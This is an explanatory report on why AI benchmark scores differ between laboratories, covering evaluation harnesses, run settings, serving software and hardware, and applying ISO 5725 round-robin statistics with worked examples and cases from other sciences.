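# Round-robin comparisons of AI capability evaluations: does disagreement come from the analysis pipeline or the hardware?

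## What is being compared when laboratories run the same AI benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to measure what an AI model can do. Developers, the organisations that build models, publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Universities, companies and government institutes run the same benchmarks to check or rank those models. In this report, a laboratory is any organisation that runs an evaluation, whether or not it builds models.

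Two laboratories that run the same benchmark on the same model often get different scores. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Such a gap could come from the analysis pipeline, which is roughly whatever a laboratory does to turn a model's answers into a score, or from the hardware on which the model ran. Finding out which requires some knowledge of the steps between the benchmark's questions and the final score.

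### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Each entry in its file holds a question, four options and the correct answer, which is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, uses it to show how many decisions even a simple benchmark leaves to whoever runs it. Laboratories rarely run the code that came with the benchmark. They re-implement it inside a harness, the program that sends a benchmark's questions to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. IBM Research counts more than two dozen harnesses.

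The harness first wraps the question in a prompt template. The template in EleutherAI's harness ends with an invitation to think step by step. OpenAI's simple-evals requires a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter, while the script that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models requires the letter and includes no instruction to reason. The three also have different default temperatures: 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next token (a word or word fragment that the model processes as a unit). A laboratory may also add worked examples to the prompt, and it sets a token limit, the maximum length of an output. All of these are run settings, the laboratory's choices that affect the outputs.

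The choice of prompt and temperature may not matter much on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI tried several of each with gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has so few questions that chance could explain this spread. Developers' published scores also match those of independent runs.

The laboratory then usually sends the request to an outside provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The provider is either the model's developer or, if the model's weights are public, any company that hosts a copy. A laboratory can also host public weights itself. In either case, an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model and generates text token by token. The serving software consists of this engine and the provider's interface, defaults and limits. The computation runs on accelerators, mostly graphics processors, and a large model needs several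 at once. Epoch AI notes that even how an operator splits a model across them has a small but measurable effect.

The model returns text, and the harness has to find the answer in it. For GPQA-Diamond, the harness normally applies a search pattern, compares the letter it finds with the answer key, and marks the question right or wrong. Other benchmarks need more complex graders. A coding benchmark runs the model's program against a suite of tests, and SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, uses a second language model to extract and mark the answer. The harness then averages the marks, which requires a rule for counting failed requests. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public results, it normally makes sure that no failed requests remain.

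Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models, write the path as a chain of functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the innermost term outward, D is the dataset, P the prompt specification, m the model, I the inference procedure that produces the outputs, E the extraction and scoring, and A the rule for combining marks into the score S. The model is only one of several arguments, so a laboratory that changes any of the functions can change S without changing m.

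### When the model acts as an agent

Many newer benchmarks require a model to do something on a computer. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, each task in that benchmark is a folder with an instruction, a container (a self-contained software environment) and a test script. A model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps.

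*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a scaffold runs. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, a list of tools and the record of earlier steps. It then reads the model's output as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold passes it on, handles any errors and adds the result to the record, condensing the record as it grows. It stops after some number of steps. The paper calls this software the "harness", which can be confused with the program that runs the whole benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first the "agent harness" and the second the "evaluation harness".

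The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container, and the grader often inspects what the agent left there. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Hardware therefore affects an agent's score in two ways, through the accelerators that run the model and through the processors and memory of the sandbox. A program that needs more memory than the sandbox has will crash, even if the agent's plan was good. Time limits are hard to classify because the limit is a setting, but the speed of the machines affects whether an agent reaches it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrated its time, processor and memory allowances and gave every task a flat eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

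### Four places where laboratories can differ

| Place | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Answer extraction, grading, exclusions, averaging |
| Run settings | Prompt, worked examples, temperature, token limit, scaffold |
| Serving software | Inference engine; the provider's interface, defaults and limits |
| Hardware | Accelerators; processors and memory of the machine in which an agent works |

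In its narrow sense, "analysis pipeline" means scoring alone, which is everything done to the outputs after the model produces them. The broad sense also includes the run settings. Some writers use "pipeline" even more broadly. Berriche and colleagues include the serving backend in their inference stage, and Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of controlled measurements on openly available models, includes the low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic. So a finding that scores depend on "the pipeline" may concern any row of the table.

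In practice, a change counts as scoring if a laboratory can make it using outputs it has already saved. Berriche and colleagues sort their experiments this way, into re-scoring, which holds the outputs fixed and so isolates the change exactly, and re-generation, which needs new outputs. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench use the same distinction in their version numbers. A change in the first digit means "rerun" (new tasks, prompt fixes, different resources for the agent), a change in the second means "regrade" (a corrected grader), and a change in the third means that old results remain usable.

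The border also matters because laboratories can have good reasons to choose different run settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies on five continents, recommends that the "evaluation of outputs" should always be comparable. For the "generation of outputs", its advice depends on the laboratory's purpose. A laboratory measuring a model's best performance should look for a prompt that suits the model, while one testing a particular prompt should hold that prompt constant. Two such laboratories could correctly report different scores for the same model.

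Serving software needs its own row because it is neither part of the analysis pipeline nor hardware. A laboratory that switches providers usually changes both the software and the accelerators, so it cannot tell from the two scores alone which change mattered. Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Most of the faults it lists involve software or limits rather than hardware. They include refused requests, empty replies and, in one case, a provider that did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason.

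Published results seldom let a reader check what is being compared. IBM Research reports that model providers named the platform serving their model 2% of the time. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of papers whose authors ran language models locally. Among the papers released without code, about 36% named the inference engine in the text.

### One missing answer, several causes

Verma ran the model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and changed only the token limit, keeping the weights, prompts and extraction rule the same. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.55% with a limit of 256. The score fell because 59.2% of the responses hit the lower limit, many of them before the final answer.

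Suppose those two runs came from two laboratories. The one with the lower score finds hundreds of responses from which the parser, the part of the harness that extracts answers, got nothing usable. The cause is a run setting, though it looks like a parsing fault. Most of those responses contain no answer, so a better parser would recover few of the missing points. The analysis pipeline therefore contributed all of the 41.63-point gap in the broad sense, which includes run settings, but none of it in the narrow sense. This ambiguity also arises in practice. When government AI safety institutes explained the differences in one of their joint tests, they named both output parsing and token limits.

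The same empty result can have other causes. Epoch AI found that serving software at three providers (SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras) cut responses off below the limit they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Some of Epoch AI's requests also hit a ten-minute timeout, which slower accelerators would in principle make more common. The fault can also be in the scoring, as when a parser written to match "Answer: C" misses a complete response that ends "so the third option is correct".

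Sometimes run settings and scoring together lower a score. The code of a cybersecurity benchmark called RedSage-Bench set the engine to stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, reached a line break while still reasoning, so the parser received nothing. Berriche and colleagues recovered 85.9 percentage points by letting the model finish, giving it enough tokens to do so, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer. The first two repairs changed run settings and the third changed scoring. A laboratory can't separate these causes from the score alone, so it needs the saved outputs and a record of why each one stopped.

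### Round robins and rival leaderboards

A round robin is a planned comparison in which several laboratories measure the same thing independently and pool their results. Chemists have long run them, and IUPAC's entry *interlaboratory comparison*, from the body that standardises chemical terms, sets out the usual steps. A coordinator plans the exercise, obtains and checks one or more items, and sends them to the participants with instructions. The participants measure and report back. The coordinator evaluates the results and gives feedback, and someone acts on it. (IUPAC advises against the name "round robin" in formal documents, but it is the common one.)

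For an AI benchmark, the item would be a particular version of a model and a fixed version of the questions. If the weights are public, every participant can run an identical copy on its own machines. If only the developer can run the model, all participants query the developer's service and have little or no control over the engine or the accelerators.

Two leaderboards that list the same model differ from a round-robin comparison because nobody agreed beforehand which conditions to hold fixed and which to vary. A gap between their scores can't be interpreted until somebody reconstructs what each one did. IBM Research describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After a lengthy investigation, they concluded that the scores came from different harnesses.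 EveryEvalEver, a shared database that IBM Research helps to lead, keeps such conflicting results side by side with whatever details the contributors supplied. That makes disagreements easier to find, but the laboratories still did not work to a common plan. NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in its January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

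Even a well-run round robin would not produce identical scores, because a single laboratory's scores vary when it repeats the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The score of an unchanged set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. A three-point gap between two laboratories may therefore come from this variation alone, and not from anything in the table. The international standard ISO 5725 supplies formulas for separating this kind of variation from real differences between laboratories.

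### Disagreement and shared error

Laboratories can also agree with one another and all be wrong. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), since replaced by a 2023 edition, distinguishes precision (how closely results agree with one another) from trueness (how closely their average agrees with an accepted reference value). Its example is a method for measuring sulfur that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur from a sample. Every laboratory that follows the method reports too little sulfur, so comparing their results will not reveal the error.

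Faulty benchmark questions can also lead laboratories to agree on a wrong score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as tests that did not properly specify what they checked. After repairs, the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, but their scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, so laboratories running the unrepaired version could all have agreed on scores that were too low. Berriche and colleagues looked for errors in the answer keys of their cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where models' answers differed from the key. An automated check of 998 flagged questions confirmed 238 wrong keys. Because these questions were already suspect, that rate is a poor estimate of the error rate across the benchmarks.

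When every laboratory runs a benchmark with the same error, comparing their results does not reveal it. If one laboratory runs Terminal-Bench 2.0 and another runs the repaired 2.1, the defects in 2.0 make their results disagree. Laboratories that run the same version months apart may also be running different tests, because some tasks depend on outside software that changes after release.

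## How does ISO 5725 split disagreement into parts?

Part 2 of ISO 5725 describes the basic experiment. The December 2025 edition of that part corrected only typing errors, subscripts and references, so its method is the same as in the 2019 edition.

The method treats each result as a sum of three terms:

y = m + B + e

Here y is one result, such as a laboratory's score from one run of a benchmark. The general mean, m, is the average that a large number of laboratories would get. The laboratory effect, B, is the difference between m and the average that this laboratory would get if it repeated the measurement many times. The residual, e, is what remains, and it changes from run to run. If m is 74%, and a laboratory that averages 71% scores 70% today, then B is −3 points and e is −1 point.

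With only one score per laboratory, nobody can tell B from e. A low score could come from an unlucky run or from a laboratory that always scores low. Each laboratory therefore has to repeat the measurement.

### What each laboratory does

In ISO's design, p laboratories each measure the same material n times. In each laboratory, one operator makes all n measurements with the same equipment, within a short time, and normally without recalibrating in between. ISO calls these repeatability conditions. The coordinator can also send materials at several levels, such as coals with different sulfur contents, and calculate the variances for each level separately. In an AI round robin, the levels could be models of different ability.

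The repeats have to be independent. ISO is concerned that an operator who knows the samples are identical may let the first result influence the next. An evaluation harness can break independence more directly, by storing the responses from the first run and reusing them. The later runs are then copies of the first, which makes the laboratory's results look perfectly repeatable.

Laboratories also have to agree on what stays the same between repeats, because that determines whether a source of variation counts toward B or e. If a laboratory uses the same worked examples in every run, their effect on the score is part of B, but if it picks new examples at random for each run, most of that effect is part of e. Laboratories that make different choices will therefore report residuals that include different sources of variation.

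Under ISO 5725, operators should work from the written method alone, because the aim is to learn how much results vary among people who have only the document. If the results disagree, the experts in charge consider whether the document is at fault. The approach assumes a standardised method in regular use, but ISO also allows it for a preliminary estimate when a method is less settled, which better describes most AI benchmarks.

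In ISO 5725, a "laboratory" is a combination of operator, equipment and site, so one organisation can count as several laboratories. A company could enter two teams in an AI round robin as separate laboratories if each had its own harness and machines.

### A worked example

Suppose that four laboratories each run the same benchmark on the same model three times. These scores are invented:

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
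|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 1 |
| B | 74 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 1 |
| D | 77 | 78 | 79 | 78 | 1 |

The repeatability variance, s_r², measures the spread within laboratories. Laboratory A's runs are −1, 0 and 1 points from its mean. The squares of these deviations add up to 2, and dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives a variance of 1. The other three laboratories have the same variance. Pooling here means averaging the four variances, which gives s_r² = 1.

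Next, the laboratory means have an average of 74 and differ from it by −3, 1, −2 and 4 points. The squares of these differences add up to 30, and dividing by p − 1, or 3, gives a variance of 10.

This 10 is slightly too large to be the between-laboratory variance. Even four identical laboratories would get somewhat different means by luck, because the mean of n runs has a variance of s_r²/n. Subtracting that part leaves the between-laboratory variance:

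s_L² = (variance of the laboratory means) − s_r²/n = 10 − 1/3 = 9.67

When laboratories hardly differ, this subtraction can produce a negative number, which ISO replaces with zero.

The reproducibility variance describes how single results vary when each one comes from a different laboratory. It is the sum of the other two:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r² = 9.67 + 1 = 10.67

Its square root, the reproducibility standard deviation, is 3.27 points. The laboratory effect contributes 91% of the variance in this example.

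Part 6 of the standard, published in 1994, multiplies a standard deviation by 2.8 to set a limit on the difference between two results. If two independent results have the same standard deviation, their difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large. A normally distributed difference falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8. With a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs at the same laboratory should differ by more than 2.8 points only about one time in twenty. For single runs at two different laboratories, the standard deviation is 3.27 points and the limit is about 9.1 points. These limits apply to one pair picked in advance. Four laboratories form six pairs, so the widest gap among them will exceed the limit more often.

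Averaging more runs does little to reduce the disagreement between laboratories. If every laboratory reported the mean of three runs, the limit would fall from 9.1 to 8.9 points, and with an unlimited number of runs it would still be 8.7. Extra runs make each laboratory's own average more precise without bringing it closer to the others.

"Reproducibility" has another meaning in gauge R and R (repeatability and reproducibility) studies, which manufacturers use to check measuring instruments. It normally means only the variation between the people using the instrument, without the repeatability part. If the four laboratories were four operators, their reproducibility in a gauge study would be √9.67, or 3.11, and the combined R and R figure would be 3.27.

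### Checking for outliers

One faulty laboratory can account for most of the between-laboratory variance, so ISO recommends several checks before anyone settles on final values.

Cochran's test is for finding a laboratory whose repeats vary unusually widely. Its statistic is the largest within-laboratory variance divided by the sum of all such variances. Grubbs' test is for finding a laboratory whose mean is unusually high or low. Its statistic is the distance between that mean and the average of all the laboratory means, divided by the standard deviation of the means. Mandel's h is the same ratio, calculated for every laboratory with its sign kept. Mandel's k is a laboratory's own standard deviation divided by the pooled standard deviation. The h and k values are mainly for plotting, which makes patterns easy to see.

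| Check | Largest value in the example | 5% threshold for four laboratories and three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 0.25 | 0.768 |
| Grubbs | 1.26 | 1.481 |
| Mandel's h | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| Mandel's k | 1.00 | 1.59 |

All four laboratories pass. Laboratory D is seven points above laboratory A, but the other three also differ enough from one another that D does not stand out.

If laboratory A had instead scored 66, 71 and 76, its mean would still be 71 but its variance would be 25. Cochran's ratio would then be 25/28, or 0.89, which is above even the 1% threshold of 0.864. ISO calls a value above the 1% threshold an outlier, and one between the two thresholds a straggler. The statistician first looks for a technical explanation, such as a copying mistake, and corrects the result if possible. If there is no explanation, the statistician keeps a straggler but removes an outlier unless there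 is a good reason to keep it.

Dropping laboratory D would reduce the between-laboratory variance in the example from 9.67 to 4.00. Dropping a laboratory may be reasonable when it has made a blunder and the aim is to describe how well a method normally works. But in an AI comparison meant to explain disagreement, a blunder such as a parser that misses half of the answers may be the main finding, so it would be safer to report the variances with and without the odd laboratory. ISO also cites advice from IUPAC to reject no more than two ninths of the data at any level, and one laboratory out of four exceeds that limit.

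Mandel's h is most useful when an experiment has several levels. If one laboratory's h values all have one sign and every other laboratory's have the opposite sign, ISO advises looking for the reason. In an AI round robin with several models, a laboratory that scores low on all of them may have a general fault, such as a low token limit. A laboratory that scores low on only one model may have a parser that can't handle that model's answer format.

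### Three laboratories are too few

Three laboratories took part in the joint test in which government institutes named output parsing and token limits as causes of disagreement. Grubbs' outlier test is practically useless with so few. Its ratio cannot exceed 2/√3, or 1.1547, however extreme one laboratory is, and the threshold in ISO's table is 1.155 at both the 5% and the 1% level. If three laboratories scored 80%, 80% and 20%, the test would not flag the 20% as an outlier.

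The variance estimate is also very uncertain. If laboratory effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of laboratory means runs from about half the estimate to 6.3 times the estimate with three laboratories. The upper end falls to 3.7 times the estimate with four laboratories and 1.8 times with ten. In the worked example, the means had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8 points.

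ISO's planning table starts at five laboratories. Suppose a method's reproducibility standard deviation is twice its repeatability standard deviation, and each laboratory makes three measurements. Five laboratories would estimate the reproducibility standard deviation to within about 58%, ten to within 39%, and forty to within 19%.

Extra repeats hardly help when laboratories differ a lot. If the reproducibility standard deviation is five times the repeatability standard deviation, five laboratories running two repeats each can estimate the reproducibility standard deviation with an uncertainty of 68%. Running four repeats each only lowers that to 67%. A coordinator with money for more runs would usually do better to spend it on recruiting more laboratories.

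### When each result is right or wrong

ISO wrote Part 2 for results that are continuous and roughly normally distributed. A score averaged over hundreds of questions fits that description closely enough, at least if it is not near 0% or 100%, but the answer to a single question doesn't, because it is either right or wrong.

Food laboratories have the same problem when they test whether a sample contains a bacterium. For such cases, Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, give each laboratory its own probability of a positive result. These probabilities vary between laboratories according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two parameters, a and b, and its mean is p = a/(a + b). Given its probability, a laboratory produces each result as if by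 tossing a weighted coin. The three variances are then:

σ_r² = ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

σ_L² = ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

σ_R² = ab / (a + b)² = p(1 − p)

The estimates follow the same steps as before. If a laboratory gets a proportion q of positive results in n repeats, its within-laboratory variance is q(1 − q) × n/(n − 1). The repeatability variance is the average of these variances across laboratories. The between-laboratory variance is the variance of the laboratories' proportions minus 1/n times the repeatability variance.

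Takeshita and Suzuki apply this to a study in which ten laboratories each tested for *Listeria monocytogenes* five times. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and the other two detected it three times. The repeatability variance was 0.060 and the between-laboratory variance was 0.016, which add up to a reproducibility variance of 0.076. Differences between laboratories therefore made up about a fifth of the total.

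For a benchmark, the sample would be a single question that every laboratory puts to the model several times. The reproducibility variance in the last formula depends only on p, so it doesn't show how much the laboratories disagree. If the model answers a question correctly half of the time overall, the variance is 0.25 whether every laboratory gets the right answer in half of its runs or half of the laboratories always get it and the rest never do. A report on binary results therefore has to give the between-laboratory and within-laboratory variances separately. The laboratory share, σ_L²/σ_R², equals 1/(a + b + 1).

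The statistical model assumes that all repeats within a laboratory have the same chance of success. Some benchmark questions are much harder than others, so the 500 questions of a benchmark do not count as 500 repeats of one measurement.

### How repeatable are agents' scores?

The best available measurements of repeatability for agents come from 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 set-ups, and ran each set-up ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified.

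The reported spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, which tends to widen as the number of runs grows. ISO's formulas use the standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points with a median of 1.5. Multiplying the median by 2.8 gives a repeatability limit of 4.2 points between two single runs.

A model can choose different tokens on repeated runs even at temperature 0, which should in theory make its choices identical. Bjarnason and colleagues point to three causes: rounding in the arithmetic, the way engines batch requests and split up the work, and hardware-specific optimisations. With DeepSWE-preview, one of the models tested, two runs typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th token at temperature 0. An agent builds on everything it has already written, so a small early difference can grow.

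One of their examples is a task from Django, a web framework. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Their wording then diverged slightly, and so did their first search commands. One run looked inside a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

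The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the normal setting, and for Qwen3-32B with one scaffold it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs are too few to show that this rise was real, because by ISO's planning formula they estimate a single laboratory's standard deviation only to within about 46%.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement between two agents. With the median standard deviation and the usual 5% significance level, a two-point improvement needs about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement needs 36. These counts apply only within one laboratory, because they don't account for a laboratory effect.

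A benchmark's total score can stay stable across runs while results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its scaffold with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks. The scores were all between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 17.9% of the tasks in an average run but 32.7% of them in at least one of the six. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, reports a more extreme case in which repeated runs on one task scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679, even though the software started from an identical state each time.

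### Every laboratory uses the same questions

Many published scores come with a binomial error bar. For a score p on N questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). This is usually larger than the repeatability standard deviation, so it is not a reliable substitute for repeating the run.

In one set-up tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 with a minimal scaffold averaged 63.5% on the 500 tasks. The binomial standard error for that score is 2.2 points, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was only 1.1 points, because most tasks had the same outcome every time. In five attempts, the agent would typically solve 49% of the tasks every time and fail 24% every time, so only the remaining 27% could change the score between runs.

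The difference between the two figures has a simple form. Let V be the variance of the questions' individual chances of success, so that V is large when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions. If the outcomes on different questions are independent, the variance of the score over repeated runs is:

[p(1 − p) − V] / N

The binomial formula leaves out the subtraction. It describes how much the score would vary if someone drew a new set of questions each time, which matters for judging how well a model would do on other questions of the same kind. Laboratories in a round robin all use the same questions, so the effect of an easy set cancels out when they compare scores.

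The binomial error bar can therefore hide real disagreement. Suppose two laboratories each run the Devstral-2 agent once and get scores five points apart. The binomial formula gives a standard error of about 3.0 points for the difference, so the gap could easily be chance. The measured repeatability gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and the gap is more than three times that standard error.

Laboratories can often detect such a gap without many repeats by comparing their results question by question. Suppose that laboratories A and B each run a 500-question benchmark once:

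| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 285 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 160 |

A scores 65% and B scores 60%. The 445 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. If the laboratories were equivalent, the 55 on which they disagree should split about evenly between them, and the standard error of the difference would be √55/500, or 1.5 points. The observed gap of 5 points is 3.4 times that. This comparison is called McNemar's test. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.1 points and no clear result. If each laboratory has several runs, it can use its average mark on each question instead of a single mark.

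Pairing also identifies which questions to examine. The laboratories can read the saved outputs for the 55 questions and check, for example, whether B's 40 extra failures are wrong answers, unfinished answers or correct answers that its parser missed. They can do this only if they kept the results for each question as well as the final score.

### A test item that can change

ISO gives detailed advice on keeping samples identical until the laboratories measure them. Coordinators may need to mix a powder thoroughly, seal a specimen away from the air or ship food deep-frozen with instructions for thawing. They also set a deadline for all the measurements.

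A file of public weights does not change between runs, but the provider of a hosted model can change its weights, inference engine or default settings, and users may not find out.

The effect of such a change in the model on the estimates depends on when each laboratory makes its runs. If laboratory A makes all its runs in March and laboratory B makes all its runs in April, a change at the end of March looks like a laboratory effect. If both spread their runs over the two months, the same change inflates the repeatability variance. In both cases, analysts cannot tell from the formulas that the model was the cause.

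The coordinator can reduce the problem by asking for a dated version of the model and having all laboratories run it in the same few days. One laboratory can also run a fixed set of questions several times at both the start and the end of that period. If its scores shift by more than its own repeatability allows, something on the provider's side has probably changed.

### One laboratory effect, many causes

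B contains everything that stays constant within a laboratory and differs between laboratories. For a benchmark, that includes all four places where laboratories can differ:

B = scoring + run settings + serving software + hardware

This is a simplification, because the parts can interact. A slow machine matters more when the time limit is short, for example. Even without interactions, the experiment yields only one number for each laboratory, while the equation has four unknowns. In the worked example, the between-laboratory variance of 9.67 could come entirely from token limits or entirely from accelerators, and the 12 scores would be the same. The parts can also offset each other, so a laboratory with a low token limit and a generous grader might score at the general mean.

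Hardware and serving software can also affect the residual. Rounding and batching differences can make a model's output vary from run to run within one laboratory, so part of the effect of hardware and serving software is in the repeatability variance. A small between-laboratory variance would therefore not show that they have no effect.

The same limit applies in other fields. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (Bonfiglio, Pompoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a round robin in which 14 laboratories measured the elasticity of five porous materials, such as foam and glass wool, each using its usual technique. For stiffness, the repeatability standard deviation ranged from 5% to 46%, depending on the material, and the reproducibility standard deviation from 29% to 71%. The laboratories also differed in how much they compressed the samples and whether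 they fixed them with glue, tape or sandpaper.

One laboratory tested the effect of compression separately and found that it could change the measured stiffness of some materials by a factor of about two. But laboratories that did not compress their samples also disagreed with one another, so compression explained only part of the disagreement. Bonfiglio and colleagues concluded that it was "not straightforward to separate each contribution", because ISO's analysis assumes that everyone uses the same technique. AI laboratories that use different harnesses face much the same problem.

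Researchers can learn more about the form of a laboratory effect without identifying its cause. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, analysed tests by five laboratories on lung fluid from rats that had received different doses of a nanomaterial. They fitted a line to each laboratory's results to separate differences in the baseline from differences in how strongly the measurement responded to the dose. For one enzyme, the laboratories differed in both, but mostly in the baseline. For total protein, only the baseline differed significantly.

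An AI round robin could do something similar by having each laboratory run the model at several token limits. A laboratory that scores low at every limit probably has a different problem from one that gains unusually little from extra tokens. This would narrow down the possible causes, but consistently low scores could still come from the prompt, the parser or the serving software, just as the rat study could not separate sample handling from instrument calibration. Splitting B by cause requires an experiment that deliberately varies the components. Other parts of the standard cover designs that could do this, such as nested and factorial experiments.

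## How can a round robin separate analysis from equipment?

In an ordinary round robin, each laboratory applies its own analysis to data from its own equipment, so a low result could come from either. ISO describes a small version of this problem in Part 3 of its standard. If operator 1 always works with instrument 1 and operator 2 with instrument 2, nobody can tell the operators' effects from the instruments', which statisticians call confounding. The remedy is for each operator to make measurements on the other instrument as well.

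Laboratories can't easily swap machines, but they can copy data. Most experiments that separate analysis from equipment therefore move the data around.

### Everyone analyses the same data

Materials scientists estimate the internal surface area of a porous solid from an isotherm, a curve showing how much gas the solid takes up as the pressure rises. They calculate the area by fitting the BET equation (named after Brunauer, Emmett and Teller) to a part of the curve that the analyst chooses. Osterrieth, Rampersad and colleagues (2021), in *How Reproducible Are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?*, sent 18 isotherms to 60 laboratories and asked each to calculate the areas in its own way.

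Everyone had the same isotherms, so instruments could not contribute to the disagreement. Even so, the highest and lowest areas calculated for each isotherm differed by at least 300 square metres per gram. For NU-1104, a very porous material, the areas ranged from 1,757 to 9,341 square metres per gram.

About 90% of the groups said they followed the Rouquerol criteria, the standard rules for choosing part of the curve. Osterrieth and colleagues wrote a program that tries every possible part and keeps each fit that satisfies the rules. For NU-1104, the surface areas from these fits spanned only 235 square metres per gram, so most of the disagreement came from how people applied the rules. For some other materials, such as MIL-101, the rules allowed a wide range of answers. Similarly, two programs that score an AI benchmark may disagree because the written scoring rule allows different answers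 or because one program doesn't follow it.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes a similar exercise with brain scans of 108 people. Seventy teams used the scans to test nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

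The organisers also collected the teams' intermediate maps of brain activity. Many teams had very similar maps but gave different answers, which suggested that the disagreement arose in the last steps, where a team chooses a statistical threshold and decides where a region begins and ends. When the organisers applied one threshold method and one set of boundaries to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much as before, so differences between the maps were also enough to produce disagreement.

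AI laboratories could collect intermediate results in the same way, by saving the answer each parser extracted as well as the final mark. That would show whether two scoring programs extracted different answers from an output or extracted the same answer and marked it differently.

### One analyst processes everyone's data

Giving everyone the same data shows how much analysts disagree, but not whether the instruments would have added more disagreement. To measure how much the instruments contribute, a coordinator can collect raw data from every laboratory and analyse it all the same way.

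Zhao, Ghirlando and colleagues (2015) separated analysis from equipment in *A Multilaboratory Comparison of Calibration Accuracy and the Performance of External References*, a study of analytical ultracentrifuges, which spin a solution and record how fast the molecules in it sink. They sent three kits around 67 laboratories with 79 instruments. Each kit held a protein sample from the same stock, a temperature logger and a steel mask with edges at known distances. One person then analysed all 129 data sets with the same method.

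The results for the protein ranged from 3.655 to 4.949 svedbergs (the unit for how readily a molecule sinks), with a standard deviation of 4.4%. People in the field generally thought that instruments agreed to within 1%. When the researchers brought the three kits together midway through and at the end of the study, the kits' corrected results agreed to within 0.4%, so differences between the samples did not cause the spread.

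The logger and the mask helped trace the causes. Rotors that should have been at 20 °C ranged from 18.6 to 21.6 °C, and three instruments had errors of 16–19% in their distance scales. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for errors in temperature, distance and time, the standard deviation fell to 0.7%. The corrections removed about 97% of the variance, so equipment caused most of the variation in this case.

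However, that equipment included software. Nine instruments recorded times that were wrong by about 10%, apparently because they still ran a faulty version of the manufacturer's data-acquisition program. If an AI comparison considered only analysis and hardware as sources of disagreement, a fault in the serving software could similarly be attributed to hardware.

The round robin on foams and glass wool by Bonfiglio and colleagues can't be counted as another case in which equipment dominated, because the laboratories' techniques differed too. The only laboratory to test the materials along the slab reported much higher stiffness for the fibrous ones. Those materials are not equally stiff in all directions, so that laboratory may have correctly measured something different from the others. The samples also varied, with a standard deviation of 29% in the density of the felt specimens.

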